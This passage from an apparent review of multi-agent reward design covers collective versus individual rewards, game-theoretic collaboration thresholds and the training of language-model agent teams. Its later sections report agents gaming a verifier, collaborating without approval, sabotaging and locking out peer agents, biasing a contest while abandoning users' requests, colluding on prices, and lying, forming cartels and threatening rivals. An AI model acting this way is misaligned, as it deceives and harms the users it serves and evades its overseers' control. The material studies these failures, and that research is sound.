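3. If they conflict and the agent expects to earn more than the average, it follows the collective gradient after removing the part that would harm itself.

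For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the agent's own reward and (−1, 1) for the group's. The table shows how fast each reward initially changes when the parameters move in a given direction.

| Rule | Direction | Own reward | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, w = 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| FCGrad, agent below average | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 |
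| FCGrad, agent above average | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

The weighted average lowers the agent's own reward to raise the group's, even when the agent's reward is already low. FCGrad reduces the group's gain so that neither objective falls.

Kim and Sycara prove that, for small enough steps, an FCGrad update never lowers the agent's own expected reward or the group's. However, the proof covers one agent's update at a time. If one agent learns to take apples that another would have eaten, its own reward rises and the group's average may stay the same. FCGrad therefore allows the change, even though the other agent loses reward.

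Kim and Sycara also prove that an agent's expected reward converges to the group's average if conflicts keep occurring for as long as the two differ. If this is true for every agent, they all end up with the same expected reward. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may stop too early, partly because of the weight used when the gradients agree.

Equalizing rewards can reduce the total. In one version of a coin game, 15 of every 16 coins are green and one is red. An agent gets 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 for every 16 coins and the red agent earns 1. If the red agent also takes $x$ of the green coins, the green agent earns $15 - 3x$ and the red agent earns $1 + x$. Their rewards are equal at $x = 3.5$, where each earns 4.5 and the total has fallen from 16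 to 9.

Kim and Sycara trained agents on this game and on four-player versions of the river and harvesting games, in which some players always started closer to the apples. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises as earnings become less equal.

| Training method | Coins | River | Harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
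| Collective reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Fixed weighted average of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

As in earlier experiments, collective reward alone produced very unequal earnings in the river game. FCGrad reduced this inequality, and the group earned about as much. But a fixed weighted average achieved most of the reduction, from 0.558 to 0.266, so FCGrad's special treatment of conflicts accounts for only a small part of it. In the harvesting game, the group earned more with FCGrad than with collective reward alone, and earnings were more equal.

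FCGrad still needs a weight for when the gradients do not conflict. Kim and Sycara used 0.5 for the coin game, 0.7 for the river game and 0.8 for the harvesting game. In the harvesting game, weights between 0.7 and 0.8 gave the best combination of high and equal rewards. The method also requires each agent to have access to the others' rewards and to estimate separate values for itself and the group.

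### Is more collective weight always better for the group?

Several of these results show that a group doesn't always gain when its members care more about it. Some individual reward helped the predators, the chord players and the Dota 2 agents early in training. Willis and colleagues' agents also earned more when they kept part of their own rewards than with a full team reward. In all these cases, the collective reward measured what the researchers wanted, but the agents learned better from a mixture of individual and collective reward.

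Groups can do worse when agents put too little weight on collective reward. In Kim and Sycara's river game, agents trained only on their own rewards failed to learn to cooperate. In McKee and colleagues' apple-patch game, the agents that aimed to give everything to others earned the most as a group. The best weight seems to depend on how much an agent's own reward already encourages it to help the team and how hard it is to learn from the team's result.

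Giving a synergy bonus more weight can do harm even if the agents learn perfectly. In the two-goal game, raising w past 2/3 can lead both agents to pursue the same goal and lower the real total from 6 to 4. This helps only if matching adds a total benefit of more than 2 that the personal values leave out.

A weight of exactly 1 also removes agents' reason to prefer a better shared goal to a worse one. Suppose all eleven agents value A at 3 and B at 1, and one of them has five partners pursuing each goal. At w = 1, that agent is indifferent between the two, and the group could easily end up on B. At any weight below 1, the agent chooses A. A small personal weight can therefore help the group choose the better goal, although it won't get a group that has already settled on B to switch.

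A larger bonus raises the agents' total reward even when it doesn't improve the outcome, so a designer should compare weights by a measure other than total reward. The experiments in this section used measures such as the number of steps to a catch, games won or apples eaten. For a bonus that stands in for a user's convenience, the measure could be how long the user takes to finish the job.

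## What do collective rewards do to teams of language models?

A language model has already learned a great deal before developers train it to work in a team, and it can discuss a problem with its partners in ordinary language. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring answers more likely.

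In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt's "advantage" depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage. The "group" in the name is a group of attempts, not of agents. When a team answers the question, each attempt is a whole run by all its members. The collective term affects training through the reward.

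Because each attempt's reward is compared with the average, a synergy bonus affects learning only on questions where some attempts earn more of it than others. If the agents pursue the same goal in all eight attempts at a question, the bonus raises every reward and the average by the same amount, so it cancels out.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed work in this area up to May 2026. Most of the larger systems combined several kinds of reward. In every such combination Zhang found, the researchers had set the weights by hand rather than having them adjust automatically during training.

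### When is collaboration worth it?

Park and colleagues analyse this with the simplified model behind MAPoRL, their method for training language models to debate a question. In each turn, an agent either collaborates, by offering a partial or exploratory idea, or acts independently, by using a conventional approach. There are three rewards:

- $R_{\text{ind}}$ is the reward for a turn of acting independently.
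- $R_{\text{col}}$ is the reward for a turn of collaborating. It is lower, because an exploratory idea is less likely to be correct straight away.
- $R_{\text{syn}}$ is the reward each agent gets per turn once the agents have collaborated enough. The model sets it to 1.

In the shortest version, two agents play two turns, and both must collaborate in the first turn to reach synergy. (In the paper's main text, every agent's collaborative moves count towards the threshold, but in its calculations, only turns in which both collaborate do.) An agent gains nothing by collaborating in the last turn, so only the first choice matters. The table shows an agent's total reward.

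| | Partner collaborates | Partner acts independently |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates | $R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{syn}}$ | $R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{ind}}$ |
| Agent acts independently | $2R_{\text{ind}}$ | $2R_{\text{ind}}$ |

If the partner collaborates with probability $p$, collaborating is worth $R_{\text{col}} + pR_{\text{syn}} + (1-p)R_{\text{ind}}$ on average. This is at least $2R_{\text{ind}}$ when

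$$p \ge \frac{R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}}{R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}}$$

The numerator is what the agent gives up now, and the denominator is what it gains later if its partner also collaborates. Suppose acting independently is worth 0.7 and collaborating is worth 0.5. The agent should then collaborate only if its partner does so at least two-thirds of the time, much like the hunter who needed a 3/4 chance of having a partner.

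When both agents learn, $p$ is no longer fixed. Collaborating together is an equilibrium if $R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{syn}} > 2R_{\text{ind}}$, but so is acting independently. Park and colleagues therefore give each agent a small extra reward for randomness and ask where the agents end up as that reward shrinks to zero. By a known result in game theory, they reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one an agent would choose if $p$ were 1/2. They therefore collaborate if

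$$R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$$

In the example, the agents collaborate only if the synergy reward exceeds 1.1. With a synergy reward of 1, they act independently and get 1.4 each, although they would get 1.5 each by collaborating. Raising the synergy reward to 1.2 leads them to collaborate, which is the paper's argument for adding incentives in training.

The paper states this condition with $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$ swapped on the right-hand side, although its proof has them the right way round. As printed, the condition would wrongly predict collaboration at a synergy reward of 1. When randomness is very low, two agents that both act independently have no reason to change, so the equilibrium isn't unique, although the paper says it is for any given amount of randomness. The result applies to agents whose randomness starts high and gradually falls.

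Park and colleagues also use the model to argue that developers need to train agents together. Their calculations for games of 10 and 20 turns support this better than the two-turn version does. In the longer games, an agent whose fixed partner collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time mostly avoided collaborating, while two agents that adapted to each other collaborated far more often. The two-turn version gives little support because two learners need the same synergy reward as a single learner whose partner collaborates half the time, and a single learner whose partner collaborated 60% of the time would need a smaller one.

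### Training models to debate

In the experiments with language models, each agent first answers a question alone. It then sees the other agents' answers, with a score for each, and may revise its own. The scores come from a "verifier" model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The majority answer after the last turn is the group's final answer. The researchers mainly used Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on school mathematics problems and on a language task that asks whether a statement follows from a passage. The verifier judged about 91% of answers correctly in mathematics and 92% in the language task.

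The paper describes three ways to turn these scores into a reward. An agent can receive the score of its current answer, the average score of its current and later answers, or a combination of its current score and everyone's later scores. Only the third option includes its partners' scores. The main text presents this third option, but the training settings refer to the second. The agents may therefore not have been rewarded directly for their partners' answers, although an agent would still gain from helping a partner whose better answer later improved its own.

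Untrained teams didn't benefit from longer discussion, while trained teams improved with each turn. This was true even when the researchers trained a team on one task and tested it on the other:

| Test | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Mathematics | Trained on the language task | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Language task | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
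| Language task | Trained on mathematics | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The first turn is the same for both teams because training covered only the later turns. When the trained models had to answer without seeing a discussion, they did no better than the original model, so they had learned to use other agents' answers rather than to solve problems themselves. Part of this skill may be trusting the answer with the highest verifier score.

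The researchers trained the model to imitate the best 1,280 of 12,800 debates, but its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points in both the second and third turns.

Park and colleagues then added incentives for collaboration. An agent earns α₀ for correcting its own answer when the majority is wrong, and α₁ for doing so when the majority is right. It is also rewarded when the majority moves from a wrong answer to the right one, by β₀ if the agent had given a wrong answer and by β₁ if it had given the right one. Changes in the opposite direction bring an equal penalty. None of these incentives rewards agreement itself, whereas a plain synergy bonus for giving the same answer would also reward an agent for joining a wrong majority.

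The effects were small. With α₁ set to 2, corrections towards a correct majority, minus changes away from one, rose from 17.6% to 19.2% of cases. The paper also reports a 2.6% relative improvement from α₀, but the baseline for that figure doesn't match the proportions in the same table, which show almost no change. In the results for β₀ and β₁, the incentives to influence others, the table's column labels appear to be swapped. Going by the proportions, each incentive improved its intended outcome by less than 0.3 percentage points.

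Agents also found ways to raise the verifier's score without reasoning better. They wrote very short answers, repeated text and added symbols after the final answer, so the researchers penalized each of these behaviors.

These experiments compare MAPoRL with untrained models and with imitation. They don't test a language model trained alongside a fixed partner, so the paper's case for training agents together depends on the calculated games. Researchers have compared the two kinds of training for teams with a leader.

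### Who receives the team's reward?

Many language-model systems have a lead agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes an early version from the AI company Anthropic, whose prompt set the number of sub-agents and their roles. This system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test while using 3.75 times as much text. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to coordinate instead of relying on such instructions. Three systems published since then differ in which agents receive the team's reward.

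The simplest rule is to give every agent the same reward. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent and up to ten parallel sub-agents to fill in large tables of facts. The agents all run the same small model and receive the same advantage, based mainly on whether the final table is correct. The researchers chose this rule because they expected a more detailed reward to give the agents more ways to cheat.

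Like any team reward, this one gives every sub-agent full credit when the team succeeds, even one that did nothing useful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't distinguish a bad plan by the lead agent from a mistake by a sub-agent. They also average the learning signal over the number of agents in each attempt. Without this step, attempts with many sub-agents would dominate training, and the lead agent could learn to create more of them without improving the answer.

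Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, used a mixed reward instead. Their method, M-GRPO, trains separate models for the lead agent and the sub-agent. If its output has a valid format, a sub-agent receives

$$0.1 \times \text{format} + 0.4 \times \text{lead agent's correctness} + 0.5 \times \text{quality of own work}$$

Another language model judges the quality of the sub-agent's work. Without the format term, the collective weight is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial, though their experiments don't compare different weights. A sub-agent that did well would often lose reward for someone else's mistake if the final answer had too much weight, but it could learn to please the judge without helping the team if the final answer had too little.

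In the third system, the sub-agents receive no reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes a method called PARL that trains only the lead agent. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the lead agent treats their answers as information from its environment. The report's reason is that whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each sub-agent did.

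The table compares a sub-agent's reward in two difficult cases, assuming its format is valid and every score is 0 or 1.

| System | Good work, but the team's answer is wrong | Poor work, but the team's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| WideSeek-R1 | 0 | 1 |
| M-GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| PARL | No training | No training |

M-GRPO gives a weight of 0.5 to the quality of a sub-agent's own work and 0.4 to the team's success, so good work in a failed team earns slightly more reward than poor work in a successful one. Swapping the weights would reverse this.

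The evidence so far favours training the sub-agents too. Hong and colleagues found that training both agents consistently worked better than training only the lead agent on three tests of web research. In their training runs, a single agent did worst. In WideSeek-R1, using the trained model for either the lead agent or the sub-agents improved the results, and using it for both worked best. Moonshot gave up this possible improvement to make training more stable. No published experiment compares the three reward rules on the same model.

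The trained WideSeek-R1 team scored 40.0% on a measure of how many table entries were correct, compared with 31.2% for the same team before training and 28.1% for a single agent trained on the same data. A single model with almost 170 times as many parameters scored 41.3%. When the number of sub-agents rose to ten, the trained team kept improving but the untrained team got worse, probably because its lead agent couldn't reconcile conflicting answers. Completely correct tables remained rare, at 0.4% of attempts.

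### A bonus for working in parallel

PARL also includes something close to a synergy bonus. The lead agent's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The parallel term rewards the lead agent for creating sub-agents. Without it, the lead agent tends to do everything itself and never learns that delegating could help. But this term alone would encourage the lead agent to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the last term rewards the lead agent when its sub-agents complete their tasks.

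Moonshot reduces both bonus weights to zero by the end of training. OpenAI did the opposite in Dota 2, raising team spirit as the players improved. The difference makes sense because team spirit gave players a larger stake in the results the designers cared about, while Moonshot's bonuses reward a way of working that may or may not help. Removing them means the lead agent eventually learns from the task's result alone. Zhang notes that the report omits the schedule, and that the field has no theory of when to withdraw such bonuses.

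Moonshot also limits the time a team can use, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel stage. Suppose the lead agent takes one step to divide 12 steps of work among three sub-agents. If each gets 4 steps, the stage counts as 5 steps (1 + 4). If one gets 10 and the others get 1 each, it counts as 11. Extra sub-agents therefore save time only if they shorten the longest job.

### Does learned cooperation spread?

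MAPoRL's agents applied what they had learned to a new task, and WideSeek-R1's training also improved its performance on ordinary question answering. Developers want this kind of generalisation, but agents may also cooperate when they are supposed to work separately. In August 2026, OpenAI said it believed that some unapproved collaboration between its agents had generalised from multi-agent training.

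Some of these agents gave up their own score to help others, which is hard to explain if training rewarded each agent only for its own result. One hypothesis, posted on an online forum, is that the agents had learned from a summed group reward, which is full reward sharing rather than a synergy bonus. Suppose five agents work on separate problems, each with a 20% chance of success, and every agent receives the total number of correct answers. Each agent then receives 1 on average. If one agent abandons its problem to test an idea for the others, and this raises each of their chances to 30%, the average total rises to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The agent that abandoned its problem also receives this higher total, whereas under an individual reward it would lose its 20% chance of success and gain nothing.

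A reply on the same forum offered a simpler explanation. If a sub-agent learns from its lead agent's reward, following instructions is usually enough to earn that reward, because the lead agent keeps track of the goal. An agent trained this way might give up its own score when another agent tells it to, without considering the benefit to the group. This explanation applies only if sub-agents learn from the team's result, as they do in WideSeek-R1 and partly in M-GRPO, but not in PARL. The original post had already argued against part of it, on the grounds that sub-agents usually submit no answer of their own, so training them wouldn't teach them to give up a score.

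The two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent with a summed group reward should make a sacrifice when it expects the group to gain. An agent that has learned to follow instructions should make one when another agent asks, even if the group gains little. According to the reply, published accounts of the agents' behaviour contain examples of both.

OpenAI has not published the reward it used in training, so outsiders can't settle the question. In May 2026, Zhang found that public documents from OpenAI and Anthropic described how their agent teams worked but not whether training rewarded coordination itself. In August, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that public information showed only the training of sub-agents. Anderson added that OpenAI considers this training an important reason its agents deferred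 to one another. That fits the explanation based on instructions somewhat better, but it doesn't rule out a shared reward.

### Agents with conflicting goals

Capable agents don't always cooperate when they meet. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model each had instructions to translate the same shared program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. This setup resembles the two-goal game without a bonus, except that the agents share one program and can undo each other's work.

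Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested. With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. Episodes with the Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended with one agent locking the others out or with no resolution. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although some agents first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout.

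A truce between agents may still leave their users dissatisfied. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between their programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from training each agent to behave well individually. This makes it only slightly more plausible that OpenAI's agents learned to collaborate from multi-agent training, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Anderson also points out that Anthropic's own agents coordinated without approval during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

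Agents can also cooperate too readily without any group reward. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product and told each one to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Individual profit gave them a reason to collude, so a designer can't prevent collusion just by setting the collective weight to zero.

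### Cooperation without collusion

Anderson argues that developers want agents that gain from working together but don't secretly collude, and that can resist exploitation without starting needless conflicts. But purely cooperative training may make agents too willing to adopt a group's goal. Rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution gives agents a reason to exaggerate their work, or to hide it so that others can't claim it. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit one another.

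There is some direct evidence for the last risk. Claude models running competing businesses in a simulated market lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that rewarding agreement could also lead groups to choose badly. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A synergy bonus for voting the same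 way would probably lead to more wrong choices, because an agent with an important private fact would lose the bonus by disagreeing. MAPoRL's α₀ instead rewards an agent for leaving a wrong majority, but it works only if the designer can tell which answer is right.

The collective weight also doesn't determine which agents should count as partners. In the formula for a synergy bonus, the designer chooses which agents to include in $n_i$. A trained language model has no such list when it meets another agent after training. If all its training partners were legitimate teammates, it was never rewarded for distinguishing them from agents it shouldn't cooperate with. Developers could include both kinds in training and reward cooperation only with teammates, but they would need to check that the agents hadn't learned to hide their cooperation with others.
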